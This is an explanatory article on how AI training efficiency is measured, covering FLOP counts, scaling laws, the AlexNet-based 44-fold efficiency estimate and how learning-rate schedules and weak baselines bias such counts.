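# Which measures of AI progress capture training efficiency, and how research incentives shape them

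## What training efficiency means and how it is measured

Training efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a given level of performance. If an old method needs 100 units of computation to produce an image classifier that is right 80% of the time, and a new method needs 50, the new method is twice as efficient. This measure counts only the computation used to build the system. Running the finished system also takes computation, and a method can reduce the computation needed for training while increasing the computation needed for running, or vice versa.

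When training efficiency rises, more developers can afford a given level of performance, and every developer gets more performance from its existing budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Because of them, forecasters of AI want to know how fast efficiency grows. The rate they find depends on what they count and on what the people who trained the models were trying to achieve.

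Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by counting the steps they take. This is straightforward for sorting, where each list has one correct output. For a list of n items, quicksort takes about n log n steps on average, while many other methods take n². In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) proposed treating machine learning the same way, by holding performance constant and counting operations. The comparison is less exact for neural networks. Their answers are approximate, so researchers have to choose what level of performance counts as "solved", and the number of operations needed to reach it depends on how the training run was set up.

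### The cost of a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss scores these predictions. For a single prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the training program averages it over many tokens. A model's loss would be 0.69 if it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it always gave that token a probability of one.

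After each batch of text, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. A standard training run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) repeated this step 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple rule for counting them. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so a model with N parameters performs 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run over D tokens. Running the finished model involves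 no such adjustment, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

These rules are good approximations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares 6ND with a component-by-component count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that the terms the rule omits grow with input length and vocabulary size but matter less as models get larger. Chinchilla, the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, and each token it processes afterwards takes about 140 billion. By the same arithmetic, any model has used as much compute after training as during it once it has processed three times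 as many tokens as it was trained on.

A FLOP count normally covers only the final training run, not the failed and exploratory runs before it. It also omits the compute used for a larger "teacher" model when developers train a small model on the teacher's outputs. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that this makes the small model look more efficient than it was. FLOP counts also miss some real improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flash Attention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

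### Learning curves and scaling laws

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the compute used so far in a training run. Performance improves quickly at first, then levels off at convergence, where more compute brings little further gain. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that training to convergence wastes compute, because a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets a lower loss by training a larger model and stopping well before convergence.

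The shape of the curve also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually shrink it over the run, by a factor of ten in the work of Hoffmann and colleagues. Large steps early on make fast progress, but much of the final quality comes from the small late steps that settle the model into a good solution. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run noticeably worsened the result, because training stopped while the steps were still too large.

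A point halfway along a learning curve understates what the method could have done with half the compute, because a run planned to end there would already have taken its small final steps. The ranking of methods can also change during training. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two optimisers (the rules that turn the calculated corrections into updates), Adam and its variant AdamW. The AdamW model overtook the Adam model only about 80% of the way through the schedule and finished clearly ahead.

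A scaling law replaces the single curve with a formula fitted to many runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the final loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b the penalty for training on a finite amount of data. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With b at 0.28, doubling the data removes only about 18% of the data penalty, and the next doubling removes 18% of what is left. This is convergence in algebraic form.

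Because compute is about 6ND, a fixed budget means choosing between a bigger model and more data, and the formula gives the best mix. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, making it 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, and losses measured before the schedule ended made short training runs look worse than they were. This choice about how to measure training runs changed how the field used its compute. Later work, summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, adds other causes of the disagreement, including the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models and the parameters they left out of their count.

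*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

### Four questions about progress

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. One can compare the two models in four ways.

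Peak performance measures how good the best model is, regardless of the resources used to train it. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored a then-record 67.6%, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Such scores are easy to report but hard to combine into a measure of overall progress, because gains of the same size can differ in significance. Hernandez and Brown note that a five-point gain in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%.

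One way to measure training efficiency is to compare how well models perform when trained with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher is such a measure, since the two had equal compute budgets. Such comparisons are unusual because a record-setting model has normally used more compute than the one it beats. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, so even this comparison is not perfectly controlled.

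A fixed-performance measure takes an earlier result as the target and finds the least compute that now reaches it. Hoffmann and colleagues did not run the experiment needed to measure this for Gopher, but their fitted formula gives an estimate. A model with about 16 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, should match Gopher's predicted loss using roughly 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of what 6ND gives for Gopher. This fourfold reduction is calculated from a fitted curve, so any errors in the curve affect it too.

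Finally, one can ask what the model costs to run. At 2N per token, Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's operations.

The fixed-budget and fixed-performance questions are closely related. An improvement shifts the whole curve of capability against training compute, and Epoch AI describes reading that shift either sideways, as compute saved at the same capability, or upwards, as capability gained for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both from the record of released models. The cost of running a model is a separate measure, because a developer can reduce it by using more training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the popular Chinchilla recipe, about 20 tokens of data (D) per parameter (N), is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*,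 Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added a budget for running the model, at 2N for each attempt at an answer, to the 6ND budget for training. The best model was then much smaller and trained on far more data per parameter.

The compute-equivalent gain is the usual way to state a fixed-performance result. It is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take a model trained with compute C, measure its score with an improvement added, and estimate the compute C′ that would have reached this higher score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimate how little compute the new method needs to match the old score. The two procedures agree if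 the gain is the same at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues dispute that it is.

Davidson and colleagues' definition requires optimal training, meaning that C is the least compute that reaches the score. Otherwise, the ratio reflects both how good a method is and how well it was tuned.

### An invented example

Suppose an old model finishes training at 80% accuracy after 100 units of compute. A new model reaches 80% after 40 units and finishes at 90% after 200. If its developers had wanted only 80% and had chosen the model's size and training schedule for that target, they would have needed 15 units. The new model also costs half as much to run.

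| Comparison | Old model | New model | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 90% | 10 points better |
| Compute for the whole run | 100 | 200 | Twice as expensive to train |
| Compute when the run passes 80% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times as efficient |
| Compute to reach 80% in a run tuned for it | 100 | 15 | 6.7 times as efficient |
| Relative cost per output | 1 | 0.5 | Twice as cheap to run |

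All five verdicts are correct. The method is the same in both rows, so the gap between 2.5 and 6.7 comes entirely from what the new model's developers were aiming for. If the old model was tuned for 80%, only the 6.7 meets the condition that training be optimal. The table has no row for the fixed-budget question because nobody in the example trained the new model for exactly 100 units. Its accuracy 100 units into the 200-unit run would be a poor substitute, because the learning rate would still be high.

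If both are language models, the compute rules imply that the new one takes half as much compute to run because it has half the parameters. Since it also took twice as much compute to train, it must have been trained on four times as much data. Its developers may have accepted more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run it.

The numbers differ in how hard they are to obtain. Anyone who finishes a training run has the final accuracy. The 40 is available only if someone saved and published the learning curve, and the 15 only if someone did a separate run to match an old result efficiently.

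## Counting the compute needed to match an old result

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected comparisons of old and new algorithms for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the long-term risks of AI. She covered Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had generally contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had.

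Grace could make the comparison easily for satisfiability, where contests recorded how long each program took on each problem and reused some problems in later contests. She could see how much faster the best program solved the same problem two years later. In chess, she had to estimate how much of the rise in playing strength came from faster computers and credit the rest to software. For machine learning, she had mostly accuracy scores, with no record of the computation used to reach them. She also warned that estimates like hers tend to be optimistic, because authors write about problems where progress has been fast and developers improve what they can measure.

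In 2020 Hernandez and Brown, at the AI company OpenAI, measured how the compute needed to match an old image classification result had changed over time. One of their precedents was a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems, on which commercial solvers had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. As they note, the benchmark was designed by the head of a company that sells such a solver. Machine learning had no equivalent. Its results came in incompatible units, such as accuracy for images and Elo ratings for games, and most papers reported a higher score without separating the contribution of a better method from that of a bigger budget. Holding performance constant removes both problems. It also gives credit to researchers who match an old result with less compute but lack the budget to set a new record.

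Hernandez and Brown measured compute for training rather than inference because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. They counted operations because arithmetic, not memory or communication between chips, was usually the bottleneck in their own research. Dollar costs, such as those from the training contest DAWNBench, also fall when hardware gets cheaper, so they measure algorithmic progress less directly.

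### The AlexNet count

They chose AlexNet as the old result, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, it mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entrant mislabelled at least 25%. AlexNet set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and researchers were still using ImageNet in 2020, so the comparison could cover a long period.

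Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which means that the correct label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then took open-source versions of 15 later designs and trained most of them with the settings that came with the code, apart from a smoother learning-rate schedule. For each design they noted how many epochs (full passes through the training images) it took to reach the target. The compute is then

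operations per image × images per epoch × epochs to reach the target × 3

The factor of 3 is the same one that turns 2N operations per token into 6N for a language model.

AlexNet performs 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Multiplying these three numbers together, and then by 3, gives about 2.7 × 10^17 operations. A computer that performs a trillion operations per second performs 8.64 × 10^16 in a day, or one teraflop/s-day, so training AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, performs 0.39 billion operations per image and matched AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs. Its training took 6.0 × 10^15 operations, or 0.069 teraflop/s-days, 44 times less than AlexNet's.

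The paper's appendix mistakenly lists 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0 under the heading "teraflop/s-days", which would mean that each model took about 86 times as much compute to train as it did. The entries make sense as units of 10^15 operations, and they include the factor of 3 that the formula below the table omits. OpenAI's announcement of the study has the correct values, 3.1 and 0.069. The labelling error does not affect the ratio of 44.

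The 79.1% top-5 accuracy that later models had to match comes from the open-source version of AlexNet, while the original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%. Part of the gap may come from differences in testing, since Hernandez and Brown scored one crop of each image and could not establish whether the original figure was obtained the same way. If the original model itself was better, later models had an easier target than the published result.

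### What the count found

A 44-fold reduction in compute between 2012 and 2019 is about five and a half halvings in seven years, which Hernandez and Brown report as efficiency doubling every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have cut costs by a factor of 11.

Six models held the record for the least compute. A design can save compute by needing fewer epochs or by doing less work in each epoch, and the total reduction is the product of these two reductions.

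| Record holder | Date | Epochs to target | Billion operations per image | Reduction from fewer epochs | Reduction from cheaper epochs | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
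| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less compute in total to match AlexNet's result. The ShuffleNet designs, intended for mobile devices, used very little compute per epoch but needed more epochs than GoogLeNet. EfficientNet-b0 set the record for least total compute because it needed only four epochs, although each used nearly three times as much compute as a ShuffleNet epoch.

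The doubling time makes progress look steadier than it was. After GoogLeNet, nobody set a new efficiency record for 31 months, and then three came within 15 months. More accurate classifiers were also not always more efficient. VGG-11, a 2014 design, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to several ideas. GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet use sparser connections, so each part of the network takes input from fewer others. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, had cut the compute needed to match another image model by a factor of 14 in its inventors' own tests. Residual connections let a signal skip past a layer, and later designs matched the size of the network more carefully to the task. EfficientNet's design came from an automated search, which may account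 for much of its 1.8-fold lead over ShuffleNet v2. The count leaves out the compute used in that search. Hernandez and Brown did not test most of these ideas separately, and say the gains may not simply multiply.

The factor of 44 is also sensitive to exactly when each model's training stops. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there. A single extra epoch for EfficientNet-b0 would have reduced the gain from 44 to about 36.

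They repeated the exercise with a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design. They report that EfficientNet-b1 reached it with a tenth of the compute, a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for the first target, because they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target. But the figures behind the 17-month estimate are inconsistent. OpenAI lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a 23-fold reduction, but gives the reduction as 10-fold in the same row. If the compute figures are right, the doubling time between the two listed dates is about 12 months. The agreement between the two targets is therefore weak evidence that the choice of target hardly matters. In translation and Go, they found faster gains over shorter periods.

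### Gains made before the first measurement

A fixed-performance measure starts from an old result, so it cannot include the progress that made that result possible. AlexNet's reduction factor is 1 by definition, no matter how much compute an earlier method would have needed to match its performance.

Hernandez and Brown think this missing gain is large. To measure the gain from AlexNet itself, someone in 2012 could in principle have enlarged an older system until it matched AlexNet, then divided the compute used by AlexNet's, but nobody ran the experiment. They use Go as an example. DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, to play at AlphaGo's level. If the comparison goes back to when the only available method was to try every possibility, the saving is astronomical. They conclude that new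 capabilities probably account for more of algorithmic progress than the gains they measured, and that their 44-fold figure may be a strong underestimate for image classification. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, Hernandez described the 25-fold gain up to 2018 as "more like a floor".

AlexNet is an awkward example for this argument, because much of its success came from using more compute. Yann LeCun, who pioneered this type of network, called the method his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks in a 2013 email that Grace reprints. He gave the credit to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs" (graphics chips), but running the same operations faster does not reduce their number. Hernandez similarly says in the interview that the ingredients of AlexNet had existed for 10 or 20 years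 before there was enough compute to use them. AlexNet may therefore have brought only a modest new saving in operations over earlier convolutional networks.

AlexNet's compute saving over its rivals in the 2012 ImageNet contest could be enormous or have no meaningful value. If a rival method's accuracy levels off below the target, no amount of compute will get it there, and the ratio of its compute to AlexNet's is infinite. For such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend plotting performance against compute instead of quoting a single number. The contest scores offer only an indirect check, because they measure accuracy, not compute. AI Impacts finds that AlexNet's error rate was not more than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend is based on only two years of earlier contests.

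A large missing gain would also not necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose that the ideas behind AlexNet had cut the compute needed 100-fold since 1989, when LeCun and colleagues published a convolutional network for reading handwritten postcodes. That gain would average one doubling every 42 months over the 23 years to 2012. Even a 1,000-fold gain would average one doubling every 28 months, much slower than the pace measured after 2012, so including the earlier period would raise the total saving but lower the average rate.

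The argument is stronger for capabilities that first appeared after 2012. ResNet-50's 92.9% accuracy was also beyond AlexNet with any amount of compute anyone had tried, and the AlexNet count omits this gain. Measuring it requires an estimate of how an older method would perform with far more compute than it ever received. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) makes such an estimate by fitting a formula to published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models. In the formula, accuracy depends on compute, the amount of training data and the year. The year term measures how much better later models did with the same resources, and dividing it by the compute term converts that improvement into an equivalent increase in compute.

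By this method, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, nearly twice as fast as in the AlexNet count. This fits the claim that 44 is too low, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the AlexNet count's 16 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months gives a gain of several hundredfold, while halving every 25 months gives about tenfold.

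Erdil and Besiroglu think that Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which early models could reach with a bit more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimates give this explanation only limited support, because the low target cannot by itself explain Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. AlexNet's first guess is right about 63% of the time, and Erdil and Besiroglu's formula already gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60%. For 84%, it gives 5.4 months. It gives 0.7 months for 88%, but that target is slightly above what recent top models had achieved without extra training data, and a fitted formula is least reliable at such extremes.

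They also suggest that modern software libraries helped the re-implemented models, but faster libraries should make little difference to a count of operations. Hernandez and Brown do mention a related bias. Their AlexNet probably started training from better initial parameter values than the original, which makes the old method look better and the progress since then look smaller.

The evidence supports treating 44 as a lower bound on the total saving relative to methods that came before AlexNet, though nobody has measured how much higher the true figure is. The evidence that efficiency grew faster than the 16-month rate after 2012 is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues find that in language modelling, too, the measured gain depends strongly on the reference point and the scale of compute. As a guide to AI in general, 44 may also be too high, because Hernandez and Brown measured only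 tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where everyone agreed that progress had been large. Grace had warned about this selection problem.

### OpenAI's public record

Hernandez argued in the interview with Koehler and colleagues that the count was trustworthy partly because nobody had been trying to improve it. Most researchers wanted the best final performance, and those who worked on efficiency usually tried to make trained models more efficient to run. OpenAI then set out to draw more attention to training efficiency by promising to keep a public list of the models that reached set levels of performance with the least compute. The list would start with two levels each in image classification and translation, and OpenAI invited outside researchers to contribute.

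The list was OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), where SOTA means "state of the art". OpenAI created it in April 2020 and last changed it on 1 June 2020. In a copy from 2025, OpenAI's newest entries were the two EfficientNet results from May 2019, and the folder for supporting calculations held only a placeholder file.

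## How tuning for final performance biases that count

EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs, but its developers designed it for the best accuracy at the end of a longer run. Hernandez and Brown point out that only AlexNet was heavily optimised for AlexNet-level performance, because developers normally tune a model for its performance at convergence. Their count therefore compares an old model at the end of its run with newer models near the start of theirs. Any compute that the newer models waste early on makes progress look slower than it was.

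### How the learning rate delays the crossing

Much of the waste comes from the learning-rate schedule. AlexNet's schedule cut the rate to a tenth every 30 epochs and kept it constant in between. With this kind of schedule, accuracy rises quickly at first, flattens while the updates are still too large, and jumps when the rate drops.

In Hernandez and Brown's first runs, many of the newer models reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate fell tenfold. Their count therefore depended on when the rate was cut, not on how fast each design could learn. Hernandez and Brown then replaced the stepped schedule with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final performance. Developers who cared only about the final score would have had little reason to prefer one schedule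 to the other.

The change could determine whether a model counted as progress. ResNet-50, whose learning curves Hernandez and Brown plot as their example, performs five times as many operations per image as AlexNet. With the smoothed schedule, it reached the target in 8 epochs and used less than half of AlexNet's compute. If it had reached it at epoch 31, it would have used 1.7 times AlexNet's compute.

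A later paper on language models, *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), helps explain the jump. It compares the loss to a river valley with steep sides. At a high learning rate the model bounces between the sides, and when the rate falls it descends towards the river. To test this, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model at a constant rate and measured the loss at points on a straight line between its parameters after 20 billion tokens and after 25 billion. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two ends of the line were on opposite sides of the valley. When they instead lowered the rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line.

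*MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small language models, describes the same pattern in the updates. Before the learning rate falls, the parameters change a lot but the loss hardly improves. Afterwards, the parameters change less and the loss falls faster. The sudden drop also appears in convex optimisation, a simpler setting where the loss has no separate valleys. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) analyses an upper bound on the loss that has two terms, one that shrinks as the learning rate grows and one that grows with it. The sudden drop comes from the second term.

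Some of the training time at a high learning rate may be wasted. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) argues that once the loss has levelled off, more training at the same rate has no effect, and that developers could lower the rate sooner with little change to the result. In the river-valley picture, training may still make useful progress along the river while the loss looks flat. On either view, lowering the rate sooner would have made the crossing happen earlier.

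Smoothing the schedule removed only part of the bias. Hernandez and Brown think the simpler shape of the new curves suggests that training for convergence may be fairly compatible with training for a lower target. However, their models still followed a schedule meant for 90 epochs, which cut the learning rate 1,000-fold in total. If the rate shrank by the same proportion every epoch, it would still have been more than half its starting value when ResNet-50 reached the target at epoch 8. A run planned to end at epoch 8 would have brought the rate close to its minimum by then.

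EfficientNet-b0 got some help with early learning from a shorter warm-up, the period at the start of many training schedules when the learning rate climbs to its peak. A developer of EfficientNet ran an experiment for Hernandez and Brown with one epoch of warm-up instead of the usual five. Five epochs would have been longer than the four the model needed to match AlexNet.

### Oversized new models and an overtrained old one

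A network that is too large for the target wastes compute on every image. Hernandez and Brown made ResNet-50 1.4 times shallower and 1.2 times narrower, and lowered the image resolution by a factor of 1.3. The smaller version was 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's performance. By their figures, that would raise ResNet-50's saving over AlexNet from 2.2-fold to about 4.7-fold, just ahead of GoogLeNet's 4.3. Resizing this one model would therefore have set a new record during the 31 months after GoogLeNet, a period in which the count includes none.

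This problem matters less for the models that set the later records. Hernandez and Brown tried larger and smaller versions of ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0, and both designs already seemed close to the right size for reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

AlexNet's own training biases the count in the opposite direction. Stopping it at epoch 62 of 90 would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. AlexNet's developers had optimised it to reach a high accuracy, not to do so with little compute. Epoch 62 also comes just after the second cut in AlexNet's learning rate, so the step schedule may have delayed AlexNet as it delayed the newer models. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the other models' schedules but kept AlexNet's. A smoother schedule might have brought AlexNet to its final accuracy sooner and so reduced the measured gain.

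The count probably still understates progress, though perhaps not by much. The 44-fold figure already includes the benefit of better early learning rates, and EfficientNet-b0 was about the right size. If a run designed to reach AlexNet's accuracy took two epochs instead of four, the gain would be 88-fold, but nobody has published such a run.

### Counting to the crossing point or to the end

The bias is larger when researchers know only the compute for the new model's whole run. Hernandez and Brown compared the Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models build on, with an earlier translation system called Seq2Seq. Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train and the basic Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, about 12 times less. But the Transformer had matched Seq2Seq's translation quality about 20% of the way through its run, and counting only the compute up to that point gives a 61-fold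 gain.

They made the same adjustment for GNMT, using a larger Transformer, and for two programs that learned Go through self-play, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. The whole-run gains and doubling times below come from the same inputs.

| New model and old model | Share of new run before crossing | Gain to crossing point | Gain over whole run | Doubling time to crossing point | Doubling time over whole run |
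|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and Seq2Seq (3 years) | 20% | 61 | 12 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Transformer and GNMT (1 year) | 68% | 9 | 6 | 4 months | 5 months |
| AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero (1 year) | 56% | 8 | 4.4 | 4 months | 6 months |

A whole-run count includes the compute the new model used to improve beyond the target. This error grows as the new model's final performance rises further above the old one's, and it would have been severe in image classification. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their models for 90 epochs, the same as AlexNet, so a whole-run count would capture only the reduction in compute per epoch. ShuffleNet v2's gain would fall from 25-fold to 5.5-fold, and GoogLeNet would appear to need 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet.

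Counting compute only up to the crossing point excludes the training done after it, but the new model has still reached the target with settings meant for a longer run. If the new model's score at that point is accurate, the compute used so far is only an upper bound on the minimum needed. Even this figure can take effort to get. Hernandez and Brown had to ask the Transformer's developers where the crossings fell on the learning curve.

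### What the bias does to the trend

An error in the total gain has a much smaller effect on the doubling time. If a count covers T months and finds a gain G, and the true gain is k times larger, then

doubling time = T / log2(k × G)

Over seven years, a 30-fold gain implies a doubling time of about 17 months, a 44-fold gain about 15 months and an 88-fold gain about 13 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months for the 44-fold gain. The largest gain is almost three times the smallest, yet the doubling times are only four months apart. If the true gain were 88-fold, an estimate of 44-fold would leave out one of about six and a half doublings.

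A constant bias also matters less as the record gets longer. If efficiency had kept growing at the same measured pace for 14 years, correcting for a missing factor of 2 would shorten the doubling time from 15.4 months to 14.1. The error cancels out in comparisons between two later models with the same bias.

A growing bias has a different effect. Suppose the count of a new model is accurate at the start, but the factor by which it understates progress doubles every three years. After seven years the factor would be about 5, the true gain would be about 220-fold instead of 44-fold, and the true doubling time would be just under 11 months. A longer record would not reduce this error, because the factor would keep growing.

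The bias may grow when the target stays fixed, because better models pass an old target earlier in their training runs, when their settings suit it less well. The AlexNet count is partly protected because small designs that need little compute set its later records. A count based on ever larger language models would be less protected.

### When researchers neglect the old method

The bias reverses when researchers tune the new method well and the old one badly. For example, many papers claim that a new optimiser trains a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these optimisers against a carefully tuned AdamW.

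They found that several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A claimed twofold speed-up could therefore come entirely from a weak baseline. Giving both optimisers identical settings does not solve the problem either, because the best settings can differ between optimisers. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

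Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time, keeping changes that clearly lowered the loss, and repeating this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data. To calculate an optimiser's speed-up over AdamW, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against its training data, found how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss, and divided that by the number the other optimiser had used. This ratio is close to a compute-equivalent gain, since good implementations of the more elaborate optimisers add less than 10% to the compute needed for each step.

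No rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW in the main comparisons. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times, and average benchmark scores did not improve. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon, one of the best new optimisers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is well beyond the sizes they tested.

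They also warn against judging optimisers partway through training. As the learning rate fell, the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once. Changing a setting such as weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first but then level off too high. They recommend comparing only final checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) from runs that have reached their planned length. So, for a fixed-performance measure, the method that reaches an easy target first may not be the most efficient way to reach a harder one.

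Researchers who tune carefully can still get different results. In a benchmark that Semenov and colleagues published at about the same time as Wen and colleagues' study, two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main cause is batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Semenov and colleagues used batches of at most 100,000 tokens in their most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Davidson and colleagues' condition of optimal training is hard to meet because what counts as optimal depends on the hardware, the batch size and how long the researchers kept searching.

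### The dispute over Kaplan's schedule

The same problem arose in the debate about how to divide compute between model size and data. Researchers express the best model size as a power of the compute budget, C^a, so a higher a means that more of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues first found a = 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5.

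Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on Kaplan and colleagues' use of one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not separately show that it changes the best model size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result, and then corrected one choice after another. The exponent changed as follows on their main dataset.

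| Training set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Counts the operations of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowers the learning rate to match each run's length | 0.57 |
| Keeps the rate constant after warm-up, but tunes the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

Matching the learning rate decay to the length of the run changed the exponent by only 0.03. With a constant learning rate and proper tuning, Porian and colleagues reproduced Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent almost exactly, and they conclude that carefully timed decay is not essential to that result. Their explanation of Kaplan and colleagues' set-up makes this plausible. At the budgets involved, the best runs never used more than 10 billion tokens. By then, a schedule of 131 billion tokens would have lowered the learning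 rate by less than 1.5%, so the rate was almost constant in all of them.

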